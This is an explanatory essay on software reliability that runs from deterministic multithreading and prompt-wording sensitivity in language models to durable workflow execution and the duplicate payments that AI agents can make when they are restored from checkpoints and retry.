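A multithreaded program runs several sequences of instructions, called threads, that share the same memory. The hardware and operating system decide how the threads' steps interleave, and the order changes from run to run. *Determinism Is Overrated* (Yang, Cui and Wu, 2013) gives the example of one thread adding 100 to a bank balance while another subtracts 100. Suppose the balance starts at 500. The first thread calculates a new balance of 600, but before it stores this number, the second thread subtracts 100 from 500 and stores 400. The first thread then stores 600, and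 the withdrawal is lost. If either thread finishes before the other starts, the balance correctly ends at 500.

The order of such steps is called a schedule. Most schedules work, a few trigger a bug, and there are far too many to test. Threads often coordinate through locks, which let only one thread at a time use some piece of data. If m threads each take a lock k times, the number of possible orders is

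(mk)! / (k!)^m

Two threads that each take a lock twice can do so in 6 possible orders, and four threads that each take it ten times can do so in about 4.7 × 10²¹. A program can pass every test and still fail on a tested input when a customer runs it, because the threads may take the lock in an order the tests didn't cover.

### One schedule for each input

Deterministic multithreading forces a program to follow the same schedule whenever it receives the same input. *Deterministic Execution for Arbitrary Multithreaded Programs* (Devietti, 2012) describes several systems that do this. Each thread works on a private view of memory, where the other threads can't see its changes. At fixed points, which the system can find by counting instructions, it merges all the changes in a fixed order. This slowed programs by about 20% on a simulated processor designed for the purpose. A software version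 for ordinary computers made them five times slower on average.

Devietti argues that determinism helps at every stage of a program's life. Bugs that depend on timing often vanish when a programmer reruns the program or attaches a debugger, but under determinism they come back every time. Testers no longer need to run the same input hundreds of times to look for a bad schedule, because if the program succeeds once on that input, it will succeed every time, including after release. Determinism also helps when a company runs copies of a program on several machines in case one breaks down, because copies that receive the same inputs behave identically.

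Recording and replaying a run also helps with debugging, but only determinism gives the guarantee about future runs. Devietti doesn't claim that determinism removes the bugs.

### Why determinism may not bring reliability

Yang and colleagues, who had also built deterministic systems, accept these benefits but argue that determinism is neither sufficient nor necessary for reliability.

Determinism isn't sufficient because it covers only exact repeats of an input. If an input changes by one bit, a deterministic system may assign it a completely different schedule, possibly one that nobody has tested. This can also make debugging harder. If a customer removes a credit card number from a bug report, the altered input may get a schedule that doesn't trigger the bug, so the programmer never sees it. Adding a diagnostic print statement can have the same effect.

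Suppose one schedule in 1,000 triggers a bug and the system assigns schedules to inputs more or less arbitrarily. A tester who tries 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. Even if none of them fail, each new input still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, as it would without determinism.

Determinism isn't necessary for reliability. A program that picks at random between two schedules can be reliable if both are correct, and a tester can easily check two. In this view, the main problem with threads is the number of possible schedules across all inputs, which determinism does little to reduce.

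Which side is right for a given program depends largely on how often it receives exactly the same input. Devietti's guarantee is very useful for a job that processes the same data repeatedly, but not for a compression program that gets a new file every time. Most agents are closer to the compression program, because their prompts contain dates, earlier messages and new tool results.

### Many inputs, few schedules

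As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose stable multithreading, in which many inputs share a small set of schedules. It works because the order of the threads' steps often depends on only a small part of the input. PBZip2, a parallel file compressor, splits a file into blocks and gives them to its threads. The file's contents affect what each thread computes, but not which thread gets which block. For any number of threads, two schedules are enough for every file, one for files that divide evenly among the threads and one for the rest. Testing 32 schedules therefore covers anything from 1 to 16 threads.

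*Determinism Is Not Enough* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2014) explains how the TERN system decides when to reuse a thread schedule. TERN records the schedule of a run and tracks which parts of the input affected it. From these it derives a precondition that a new input must meet before TERN may reuse the schedule. In a simplified version of PBZip2 running with two threads, the precondition simplifies to "number of threads = 2". If the next run also uses two threads, TERN enforces the recorded schedule, but if it uses four, TERN lets the program run normally and records a new schedule.

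The simplified program contains a real type of bug, in which the main thread may clear the list of blocks before the other threads have finished with it. The recorded schedule happens to avoid the bug, so every later run that reuses the schedule does too. Developers can also inspect the recorded schedules before release and keep only the correct ones.

Enforcing the schedules added less than 15% to the running time of most programs that Yang and colleagues tested. Having fewer schedules also made it easier to search for bugs. A tool that analysed only the permitted schedules found seven harmful bugs that earlier tools had missed, and it raised no false alarms on 10 of 18 programs. The approach doesn't suit every program. For example, pfscan searches files for a keyword and takes a lock at every match, so its schedule depends on the contents of the files, and a schedule recorded on one set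 of files is unlikely to fit another.

Pai's lecture slides, *Parrot*, describe a later system by Cui, Yang and others that needs no recordings. Parrot makes threads take turns in a fixed rotation. The team tested it on 55 real-world programs and 53 benchmark programs. Strict rotation can be very slow, so programmers can add hints. Some ask Parrot to run a group of threads together. Others let the operating system order the threads freely in a section where speed matters, which gives up determinism there. The hints cut the extra running time from 510% to 11.9%. Parrot doesn't fix data races, in which threads change the same memory without a lock, so it would not correct the bank balance.

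The table compares the four possible designs.

| Design | Schedules for one input | Schedules for all inputs | What a passed test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threads | Many | Enormous number | Little, even about the same input |
| Deterministic | One | Enormous number | The same input will work again |
| Stable and deterministic | One | Few | Inputs that share the schedule should avoid the same thread errors |
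| Stable but not deterministic | A few | Few | The same, once a tester has tried each schedule |

### The same request in other words

A system is repeatable if it behaves the same way when it receives the same input again, and stable if its behavior stays the same when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Deterministic inference makes a language model repeatable, but it doesn't make it any more stable.

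Suppose a company runs its customer-service agent on a serving engine that always returns the same bits for the same input. One customer writes "cancel my subscription" and the agent cancels it. Another writes "end my plan" and the agent moves the account to a cheaper plan. The agent could repeat each action every time it received the same request, so the second customer would always still be charged.

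In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a question's wording affects the answer. They took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each one in several ways. They discarded rewrites that were too close to the original and used two automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning. They then gave the remaining versions to 13 models with random sampling switched off. The results for GPT-4.1 were as follows.

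| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

A question counts as conflicting if, for example, the model gets it right in one wording and wrong in another. On SimpleQA, almost a third of the questions had conflicting results, but average accuracy fell by less than one point because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The smallest model tested had the highest share of conflicting questions, at 47.6%. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but both groups still had some conflicting results.

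These figures probably overstate the effect of wording a little. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed that the two asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, so a few rewrites changed the meaning. Hosted models can also change their answers even with sampling off, so some of GPT-4.1's conflicts might have appeared if the team had repeated the same wording.

The models in that study are now old. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents that browse the web, handle files and serve airline customers. They gave each agent five rewordings of every task. Many agents remained sensitive to wording, though the newest were modestly better. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, which makes the sensitivity to wording more surprising.

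Rabanser and colleagues measure this sensitivity by dividing accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, with the result capped at 1. GPT-4.1's SimpleQA results in the table above would score about 0.98, despite the conflicts on almost a third of the questions. The agents may therefore be less stable than their scores suggest.

The same study gives direct evidence that repeatability and stability are separate properties. Larger models generally handled changes to their tasks and tools better, but were often less consistent when repeating the same task. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

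Rewording a prompt doesn't always have a visible effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts to check whether its findings about how models make decisions still held, and found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models. The test only looked for a change in the overall rate, so individual answers may still have changed in both directions.

### Recording a plan once

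If a task recurs, an engineer can avoid both kinds of variation by keeping a plan that worked and running it again without the model. The LOOP Skill Engine, the system for periodic tasks in *Good to Go*, does this in five steps:

1. The user describes a task and how often to run it, such as checking the weather in Beijing every 30 minutes.
2. The model carries out the task once while the engine records every tool call, its arguments and its result. For the weather task, the agent gets the time, calls a weather program and writes the result to a log file.
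3. The engine checks the recording. It must contain at least one step that writes a file, no result with an error word in it, and no call to the editing tool, which searches for text that may have changed by the next run.
4. The engine turns the recording into a template. Where the text written to the log matches the current time or the result of an earlier step, it inserts a placeholder. It replaces the longest matches first, so that "Beijing, sunny, 25C" becomes one placeholder before the engine looks for "Beijing" alone.
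5. From then on, the engine fills in the placeholders and runs the steps in order, with no call to the model.

The method assumes that a capable model would use the same tools in the same order every time. Yagubyan tested this kind of assumption with simulated tools and found that ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences, depending on the model. The assumption is roughly right for some models and tasks, but where the sequences differ, the one the engine records is a matter of chance.

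The title of *Good to Go* promises 99% success and 99% fewer tokens. The token figure follows from simple arithmetic. The paper puts an ordinary run at 500 tokens and the recording at 1,050, and later runs use none. At one run every 30 minutes, a month has 1,440 runs, so the saving is

1 − 1,050 / (1,440 × 500) = 99.85%

For a task that runs once a day, the savings are 93%. Any system that stops calling the model would have similar savings if the task ran often enough.

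The experiments measured speed, the sequence of tools and the handling of failures, but not how often tasks succeeded. Replaying the weather task took 0.90 seconds on average, compared with 7.82 seconds with the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sequence of tools was identical across 100 replays, as we would expect from a program with no branches, but a live weather service can still return a different result each time.

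The claim about success rests on a formula. If each run by the model is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then K runs are all correct with probability p^K. With a recording, later runs repeat the first, so all K are correct with probability p. This is true if nothing changes after the recording, but it leaves out what happens when the first run is wrong. Suppose p is 99% and the task runs 1,440 times in a month.

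| | Model plans every run | Engine replays one recording |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every run is correct | 0.00005% | 99% |
| Chance that every run is wrong | Practically zero | 1% |
| Expected number of wrong runs | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 3.8 | 143 |

Recording the plan concentrates failures in a few series where every run fails in the same way, without reducing the expected number of failures. This may be an improvement for a weather log, since someone will probably notice a log that is always wrong. But for a task that sends money, 1,440 identical mistakes could be much worse than 14 scattered ones.

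Recording a plan helps mainly when somebody checks the recording, because one check covers the whole series. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten bad recordings and replaces them with good ones, the expected number of wrong runs falls from 14.4 to 1.44. Checking all 1,440 plans separately would take far more work. TERN's developers get the same advantage when they inspect schedules before release.

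A correct recording can also go out of date. The engine recognises dates and times only in certain standard formats, so if a task recorded in May saves its report in a folder called "May", the June reports will probably go there too. Text that the model composed itself, such as advice to take an umbrella, matches no earlier result and so would presumably stay in the log even when no rain is forecast.

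The engine falls back only when it detects a failure, so a replay that finishes without an error triggers no fallback, even if it wrote nonsense. If the first run crashes, takes longer than 300 seconds or fails the check in step 3, the model continues the task as usual. In the paper's general description, the model also takes over when a step fails during a replay, but in its list of scenarios, the engine logs the error and tries again later. Retrying won't help if the cause is permanent, such as a moved file.

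TERN checks every new input against a precondition before it reuses a schedule, while LOOP checks the recording once and then reuses it without checking that it still fits. *Good to Go* lists the missing protections as future work, including conditions before individual steps, checks on the format of results, and a new recording when results start to drift.

### Letting experts write the plan

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes planning away from the model. In its system, Source Code Agent, experts write the procedure as an ordinary program called a blueprint, optionally with a model's help. The program determines each next step and calls the model only for limited jobs within a step, such as explaining an error log. The same data therefore always lead to the same path, though the model's contributions can still vary.

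Qiu and colleagues tested their system on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips that must satisfy the traveller's explicit demands, such as a budget, and commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, 35.56% of the system's plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, the best competing agent. The code prevented mistakes it had rules for, and the plans broke commonsense rules 11 times, compared with 275 for ATLAS. The blueprint did less to enforce explicit demands, which the plans broke 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS.

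The exact numbers are doubtful. Only 54.44% of the system's plans passed every commonsense rule, so in a test of 1,000 trips about 456 plans would have broken at least one, far more than 11. The pass rates also match whole numbers of plans out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set, but not out of 1,000. The two systems may therefore have planned different trips.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of how the system enforces them. They put the same rules in the competing agents' prompts and reran 100 of the trips. The best competitor scored 24.5, against 37.2 for Source Code Agent. This supports the idea that a rule works better in code than in a prompt, although these scores are also hard to reconcile with the main results.

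Qiu and colleagues' examples from real operations show more clearly what the checks add. One blueprint diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. It has to copy the contents of a server's memory, which briefly freezes the server, so the server should not be handling customers at the time. Before they added a precondition, about six copies per quarter were made on servers still in use. The blueprint now stops unless the server has left the pool that receives traffic, and the number has fallen to zero. This is a before-and-after comparison using rounded figures from a company's own records, but it is easy to see why the precondition would have this effect.

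They also removed individual checks. Without one of them, the same blueprint received an empty memory report and produced an invented explanation for the leak. The path was as deterministic as before, so the check had prevented the false diagnosis. With the check in place, the blueprint stops at a named step, and an engineer can see which assumption failed.

The three systems respond differently when a stored plan doesn't fit.

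| System | What it reuses | Check before each use | If the plan doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERN | The order of thread operations in an earlier run | The input must meet the recorded precondition | Runs the program normally and records a new schedule |
| LOOP | The tool calls from the model's first run | None | Retries or returns the task to the model if a step reports an error; otherwise carries on |
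| Source Code Agent | A procedure written by experts | Conditions that the experts attached to particular steps | Stops at the step whose condition failed |

Stopping is the safer response when a wrong action would do damage, but it leaves the task undone until a person steps in. Returning the task to the model lets the work continue, but under a new plan that nobody has checked. A fixed procedure also can't help with tasks whose solution nobody knows in advance. In a set of simulated science experiments, Source Code Agent and an ordinary agent both failed on several kinds of task that required discovery, such as working out how a trait is inherited.

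TERN derives its preconditions by analysing the program's code to find which parts of the input affect the schedule. Neither agent system can do the same for its plans, because nobody can yet determine which words in a request, or which lines in a tool's output, made a language model choose a particular plan. People therefore have to write the preconditions for a recorded plan themselves, and the plan will run unchecked in any situation they didn't foresee.

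## Durable workflows: replaying recorded decisions after a crash

Durable execution also reuses recorded decisions, but only to finish the run that produced them. The software saves the result of each step as a program runs. If the machine running the program crashes, another machine uses the saved results to continue from where the first one stopped. Companies use durable execution for long business processes such as orders and payments, and increasingly for agents.

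Temporal is an open-source system of this kind. OpenAI's Codex web agent runs on it, according to Temporal (2025). Replit's coding agent also ran on it but has since moved to a competitor, Restate.

### Workflow code, activities and event history

A developer using Temporal divides a program into two kinds of code. Workflow code determines what happens next, through its loops and branches. Activities are functions that interact with the outside world, for example by calling a language model, querying a database or sending an email. Processes called workers run both kinds of code. A central server stores an ordered log of everything that has happened in the run, called the event history, in a database so that it survives crashes.

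Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as its example. The workflow adds up the price, looks up the distance to the customer, rejects the order if it is over 25 km, waits 30 minutes and sends the bill. Only the distance lookup, the wait, the bill and the final return send commands to the server, which records the resulting events. The worker adds up the price itself, so the history contains no separate event for the sum.

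As Temporal explains, after a crash a worker runs the workflow code again from the first line and takes the results of finished activities from the history. It does not restore a copy of the program's memory. Any model call in the workflow code itself would therefore go to the model again, which might return a different answer. If the call is in a finished activity, the worker reads the model's original answer from the history.

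In an agent, the loop is workflow code, while the model call and the tools are activities. A developer can write the loop without knowing which tools the model will choose.

### One run and one crash

Temporal's 2025 post gives the example of an agent that books a flight to Whistler, in Canada, and crashes before it has found a hotel. With the events filled in, the run goes roughly like this:

1. A customer asks for a ski trip. The server records the start of the run, including the request.
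2. The workflow code reaches the model call and sends a command to run that activity. The model picks the flight-booking tool with Whistler as the destination, and the server records this choice.
3. The workflow code receives the choice and sends a command to run the booking tool. The server records the confirmation.
4. The workflow code calls the model again. The model picks a hotel search in Whistler, and the server records that too.
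5. The worker dies before it can request the search. After a timeout, 10 seconds by default, the server gives the work to another worker.
6. The second worker fetches the history and runs the workflow code from the top with the original request. When the code sends the command for the first model call, the worker finds the matching event and returns the recorded answer. It does the same for the booking and the second model call.
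7. The next command, for the hotel search, has no match in the history. The worker sends it to the server, and the run continues normally.

Without the record, a restarted agent might have booked flights to Japan, leaving the customer with two trips.

Samuel Colvin of the software company Pydantic demonstrated such a recovery in a talk, AI Engineer's *From Stateless Nightmares to Durable Agents* (2025). One agent had to guess a secret object by questioning another. Colvin killed the process mid-game and restarted it. The recorded model calls returned in about five milliseconds each, and the game continued from question six. Colvin also killed a research agent at about the time it began its final analysis. After the restart, the agent reused its plan and searches but had to run the analysis from the beginning because no result had been recorded.

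### The same results, the same path

The guarantee concerns the sequence of commands. Let f be the workflow code, x the original request and r₁ … rₙ the results recorded so far, including the model's answers. The next command is

cₙ₊₁ = f(x, r₁, …, rₙ)

The history contains x and all the results, so a new worker can recompute every earlier command and then compute the next one, as long as f depends on nothing else. Edwards sets the same condition for any deterministic program. Here, the declared inputs include the model's answers.

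Temporal therefore describes agents as deterministic in execution but "NOT predetermined". The workflow takes the same path whenever it replays the same recorded model outputs, but those outputs aren't known until the model first produces them.

The agent keeps its finished work after a crash, and the model cannot reverse a decision the server has already recorded. Engineers can also use the ordered log of the run to look for faults.

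### Clocks, random numbers and new code

Vanlightly's independent explanation of durable execution (2025) includes an example of what goes wrong if workflow code depends on something outside the history. A shop's program reads the clock, then charges a customer's card the full price, or 10% less if a promotion is still running. If the program charges the discounted price just before the promotion ends and then crashes, it may not run again until the promotion is over. It then takes the full-price branch, finds no record of a full-price charge and charges the card a second time.

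In Vanlightly's second example, a program changes the data it depends on. It lets customers pay with loyalty points if they have enough and otherwise charges their card. In one run, it deducts a customer's points, fails to send a receipt and starts again. The customer no longer has enough points, so the program charges the card as well.

In both cases, the fix is to record the value that the branch depends on. Temporal provides its own functions for reading the time and drawing random numbers, which return the same values during replay. AWS's *Determinism during replay*, which covers its own similar product, extends the rule to feature flags and remote settings, because an operator may change them between the first run and the replay. Mistral AI has the same rule for its workflow product.

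Temporal also checks for such mistakes. During replay, the worker compares each new command with the event at the same place in the history. In one of Temporal's examples, a workflow draws a random number and waits four hours if it is 50 or more. On the first run the number is 84, so the history contains a timer. On replay it is 14, so the code skips the timer and schedules the next activity. The mismatch produces a non-determinism error, and the replay can't continue.

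Temporal's *Workflow Determinism* explains that comparing the program's whole memory would be stricter, but that saving it after every piece of work is impractical. The check therefore misses some differences. For activities, Temporal compares the type and identifier but not the arguments or result.

This matters in a variant of Vanlightly's shop with a single charging activity that takes the amount as an argument. Suppose the order costs $100 and the first run charges $90. After a crash, the replay computes $100, but the activity's name matches the history, so the worker accepts the recorded charge and raises no error. The customer pays only once, but the next activity may send a receipt for $100. A model call mistakenly placed in workflow code could go unnoticed in the same way if the model picked the same tool with different arguments during replay.

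Changes to the code cause the same kind of error. Suppose a workflow waits on a timer and then runs an activity, and a developer swaps the two steps while a run is waiting. When the timer fires, the code calls the activity first, but the history records a timer there. This is a problem for agents that wait days for a person's approval, because developers may release several new versions in the meantime. Temporal lets developers keep old runs on workers with the old code, or mark changes in the code so that old runs follow the old path.

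According to Temporal's *Troubleshoot Workflow and Activity execution failures*, an affected run keeps the status "Running" instead of crashing, and the server retries it repeatedly. The error message includes the command expected from the history and the one the code produced. If the operator restores the old code, the run resumes at the next retry. Temporal thus stops a workflow that has detectably left its recorded path, but the work remains unfinished until someone intervenes.

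Changing the prompt usually causes no error, because the prompt is normally an argument to the activity that calls the model. If a developer edits the prompt or switches to a newer model halfway through a run, the recorded decisions stay the same and later ones come from the new prompt or model.

### Bad plans, old data and new runs

Replay preserves bad decisions as well as good ones. Colvin's guessing agent, trying to identify a potato, began to ask after its recovery whether the object was a salad bowl, and it still hadn't found the answer after 46 steps. Similarly, if the recorded decision to fly to Whistler was a mistake, a recovered agent will still look for a hotel near the wrong airport.

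Recorded data can also go out of date. Recording a customer's loyalty points prevents the double payment in Vanlightly's example because the program doesn't look them up again. But if the program recovers a day later, it still uses the old customer record, even if the customer has moved house. Developers must decide which values should stay fixed for the whole run and which the program should fetch again in a new activity just before it acts.

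A new run has no history to replay, so if the same customer asks for the same trip again, the model may choose Japan. A failure can also lead to a new run, because Temporal doesn't recover every run. If the worker's response to the server exceeds the message size limit, the server ends the run permanently and someone has to start a new one by hand.

Agents can produce a great deal of data. In Temporal's example loop, every model call receives the whole conversation so far as an argument, and the server records the arguments of every activity. If each step adds s bytes to the conversation, n steps put about

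s × n(n + 1) / 2

bytes into the history. With 4 kilobytes per step and 200 steps, the conversation is 0.8 megabytes long but the history holds about 80. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* warns that long runs can reach the limit on history size, and recommends continuing in a fresh run before they do. Developers can also store large data elsewhere and record only a reference to it.

### Actions without a record

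Temporal can repeat an activity when recovering from a crash, although its 2025 post promises recovery "without duplicating work". Temporal's *Activity Definition* qualifies that promise. If a worker charges a card and crashes just before reporting the result, the history shows only that the activity was scheduled. The server can't tell whether the charge went through, so it tries the activity again and may charge the card twice.

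Temporal guarantees that an activity with retries will be "observed as completed exactly once". The history contains one completion and the workflow code receives one result, but the activity itself may have run several times, which engineers call at-least-once delivery.

The gap exists because the payment company and the Temporal server keep separate records, and no single operation updates both. If the worker acts first and records the action afterwards, a crash in between can cause a repeat, while recording first would risk the action never happening. Developers can choose the risk of a missed action over a repeated one by allowing only one attempt, since the server then doesn't retry after a timeout, according to Temporal's *Activity Execution*. The workflow then gets an error that doesn't show whether the card was charged, and a model that sees the error may well plan another payment.

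Duplicates from crashes may be too rare to show up in testing. In an invented example, a worker carries out 10,000 actions a day, needs 50 milliseconds to report each one after it takes effect, and crashes once a day at a random moment. The expected number of actions in the gap at each crash is

10,000 × 0.05 / 86,400 ≈ 0.006

which comes to about two a year. Slow activities add to this, because the server doesn't detect crashes directly but waits for a timeout. If an activity is still working when its time runs out, the server may start a second attempt alongside the first.

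The usual protection is an idempotency key. Temporal suggests making the key by combining the run and activity identifiers, which stay the same across retries. However, the payment company has to check the key, so it doesn't help with a service that ignores it.

If one activity queries a database, calls another service and writes a file, a failure in the last step repeats all three. Splitting it into three activities avoids that but makes the history longer. Temporal also offers local activities, which are faster because they run inside the workflow's own task. If that task times out before the server has their results, all of them run again.

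Losing a model's answer in a crash does less damage than losing the record of a payment. If the worker crashes before it reports what the model chose, the retry may produce a different plan, but no tool has acted on the first one, so the developer only has to pay for a second model call. This holds only if the activity does nothing except call the model. An activity that contains a smaller agent with its own tools could book a trip to Whistler on the first attempt and another to Japan on the second.

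### Frameworks that save checkpoints

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints instead of a full event history. LangChain's LangGraph, for example, represents an agent as a graph whose nodes perform steps such as calling the model or running tools. It saves the agent's state after each round of nodes.

According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a resumed run starts at the beginning of the node where it stopped. Suppose a single node asks the model for a destination and then books the flight. If the program crashes after the booking, the node starts over, and the model may pick another destination. Developers can prevent this by wrapping each operation in a task, whose result LangGraph saves separately. Tasks serve much the same purpose as Temporal's activities, and with both, the program can still crash after an action but before its result is saved.

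The timing of the saves matters as well. LangGraph has three settings:

- "Exit" saves only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash in the middle loses everything since it started.
- "Async" saves while the next step is already running, so a crash can lose the latest checkpoint.
- "Sync", in the Python version, finishes saving before the next step starts. In the JavaScript version, LangChain warns that later steps can begin before the save is complete, so a crash can still lose recent checkpoints.

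If a checkpoint is lost in a crash, the agent can call the model again and get a different decision from the one it has already acted on. In Temporal, workflow code normally receives an activity's result only after the server has recorded it, so a tool can't act on a model's choice that is missing from the history.

LangGraph also has a feature called replay, which restarts from an earlier checkpoint. It runs the later steps again, whereas Temporal's replay uses the recorded answers. LangChain states that models and outside services are called again and may return different results.

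By default, a developer using LlamaIndex, another framework, must decide when to take a snapshot and must write the code that resumes from it. LlamaIndex also offers a plugin that records each step in a database and recovers without that code.

| | Temporal | LangGraph | LlamaIndex by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves | Every command and activity result | State after each round, and the results of tasks | A snapshot when the developer's code takes one |
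| Where a run resumes | At the first command with no recorded result | At the start of the node that stopped | At the last snapshot |
| What starts the recovery | The server | A new call with the same run identifier | The developer's code |
| What may run again | Activities with no recorded result | Everything in the node except finished tasks | Everything since the snapshot |

Schneider (2026) argues in *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution* that LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's ADK therefore fall short for serious use. Schneider wrote for Diagrid, which sells durable execution, but LangChain's documentation supports the point about LangGraph for agents with unwrapped actions or weaker save settings. Developers can combine the two approaches, since Temporal's *Durable AI* lists integrations that run LangGraph and ADK agents on Temporal.

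### Signed execution records

Anyone with sufficient access to the database that holds an event history can normally edit that history. In June 2026, the open-source system Dapr introduced signed workflow histories to make such edits detectable, as CNCF's *Bringing attestation, provenance, and tamper-evident execution history to workflows and AI agents* (2026) describes. Dapr's *Workflow history signing* labels the feature a preview.

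Diagrid's *Verifiable execution* explains the method, which Diagrid's own product shares. It relies on SHA-256, a hash function whose output, or digest, changes if the data change. For each new batch of events, the software computes

SHA-256(digest of the previous signature, followed by the digest of the new events)

and signs the result with a key that belongs to the application. If someone later edits an event, its digest no longer matches the signature. Replacing that signature would require the key and would also break the next link in the chain. The software checks the whole chain whenever it loads the workflow, and halts the run if any part fails.

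Other systems can use such a record to decide whether to accept a request. In CNCF's example, a bank's transfer system accepts only requests from approved payment workflows, so nobody can skip the fraud checks by calling it directly. An agent inside an approved workflow could still request a transfer to the wrong person, and the record of that transfer would carry a valid signature.

For model calls, the software signs the exact output that the workflow received. Diagrid's *How does Catalyst achieve verifiability for steps that involve non-deterministic model responses?* states that the record "proves provenance, not repeatability". A signed history of the ski trip can show an auditor that the model chose Whistler and that nobody has altered the entry since. If the auditor sends the same prompt again, the model may choose Japan.

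## The repeated payment: retries when the model writes a new request

A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the request, and the bank moves the money. The agent crashes while confirming the receipt, and its framework restores it from a checkpoint saved just before the transfer. The checkpoint has no record of the payment, so the restored agent requests the transfer again under a new reference number. The bank has never seen that number and pays a second time. Bob has received $1,000, and the bank's records show two ordinary payments.

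*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that the usual protection against duplicate payments fails when a language model writes the request. A durable workflow avoids this if it has recorded the model's request, but an agent restored from a checkpoint has the model write the request again.

### What an idempotency key recognises

The reference number in this example works as an idempotency key. According to *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key, even if that result is an error, and returns it for any later request with the same key. Stripe also checks that the details of the later request match those of the first.

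| Key on the second request | Amount and payee | What Stripe does |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Returns the saved result without paying again |
| Same | Different | Returns an error |
| New | Same | Treats it as a new payment |
| New | Different | Treats it as a new payment |

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a proposed web standard, works in much the same way. A later version (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) is still a draft.

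Both designs rely on the client to send the old key with a retry and a new key with a new payment. An ordinary program can easily store the request and its key and send both again when it retries. The agent in the example wrote a new key for an old payment, so the bank could not tell that the request was a retry.

The bank also met the usual definition of safety. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checked four protocols that let agents pay for things. One of its 18 security properties is that each payment identifier causes at most one effect. Bob's two payments satisfy this property because each has its own identifier, and each identifier caused one $500 transfer.

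A deterministic serving engine would help only in some cases. If the model writes the reference number itself and its prompt is identical after the restoration, it will write the same number again. But the number will probably change if the prompt contains the time or an error message from the crash, and it will certainly change if the agent gets it from a random number tool. Determinism could also cause a missed payment if the user wants to pay Bob twice and sends the same request on two occasions, because the model might write the same number both times and the bank would then make only one payment.

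### Ten restored runs and twelve frameworks

Zheng and colleagues tested the transfer with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Qwen3-32B as the model and a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. All 10 runs that restored the agent from a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the 10 runs without a restoration did. The bank would have caught a repeated number, so the model must have sent a new one with each duplicate.

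The test is small and covers a single model. It produced 10 duplicates in 10 runs, but the true rate for this set-up could be as low as about 69% at the 95% confidence level. The paper's conclusion that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restoration therefore goes beyond its evidence.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. A simulated server accepted the approval again in both attempts when it checked only whether the approval was genuine. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every repeat.

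Zheng and colleagues collected reports of such problems in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, and found at least 45 issues affecting all 12. Users reported that CrewAI sent emails again, that retries in n8n caused repeated charges, and that LangGraph ran tools again when a run resumed. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

These reports show that the problem is widespread, but not how often it happens, because nobody counted the successful runs. They also cover different faults. Cursor's entry, for example, describes an undo function that reversed the work of unrelated agents, which has little to do with paying twice.

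### Retrying with the first request still in view

An agent can face this problem without crashing. If a payment request times out, the agent must decide whether to send it again without knowing whether the first one worked. Li (2026) tested this decision in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The instructions normally required every action to happen exactly once.

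In the basic version, only two of the eleven kinds of action that could cause duplicates accepted an idempotency key. Li then reran the tests with keys available for all eleven. The table shows how often four of the models caused a duplicate.

| What happened to the first request | What the agent saw | Duplicates, few keys | Duplicates, keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
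| It took effect | Server error | 21% | 6% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch took effect | Timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

Across all the faults Li tested, keys reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. When agents retried delayed requests, they reused the original key 432 times and changed it twice, although in some of these runs software other than the agent attached the keys. Both retries with a changed key caused duplicates, and none with the original key did.

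This seems to contradict the ten restored runs, where the number changed every time. Li's agents probably still had the first request in their prompts and could copy its key, whereas restoring the checkpoint removed the request from the prompt. A model that handles timeouts well may therefore still pay twice after a checkpoint is restored.

Before retrying, many agents look up recent payments and send the request again only if they find nothing. This usually works if the first payment has already gone through. But as *RetryBench* (2026) points out, an empty result can also mean that the payment is still on its way or that the lookup doesn't show it yet.

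Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem without a limit on how long a request may take. If the first request never reached the bank, an agent that always completes its task must eventually send another. If the first request did reach the bank but is stuck in a queue for longer than the agent waits, the agent sees the same things, so it again sends another request, and both payments go through.

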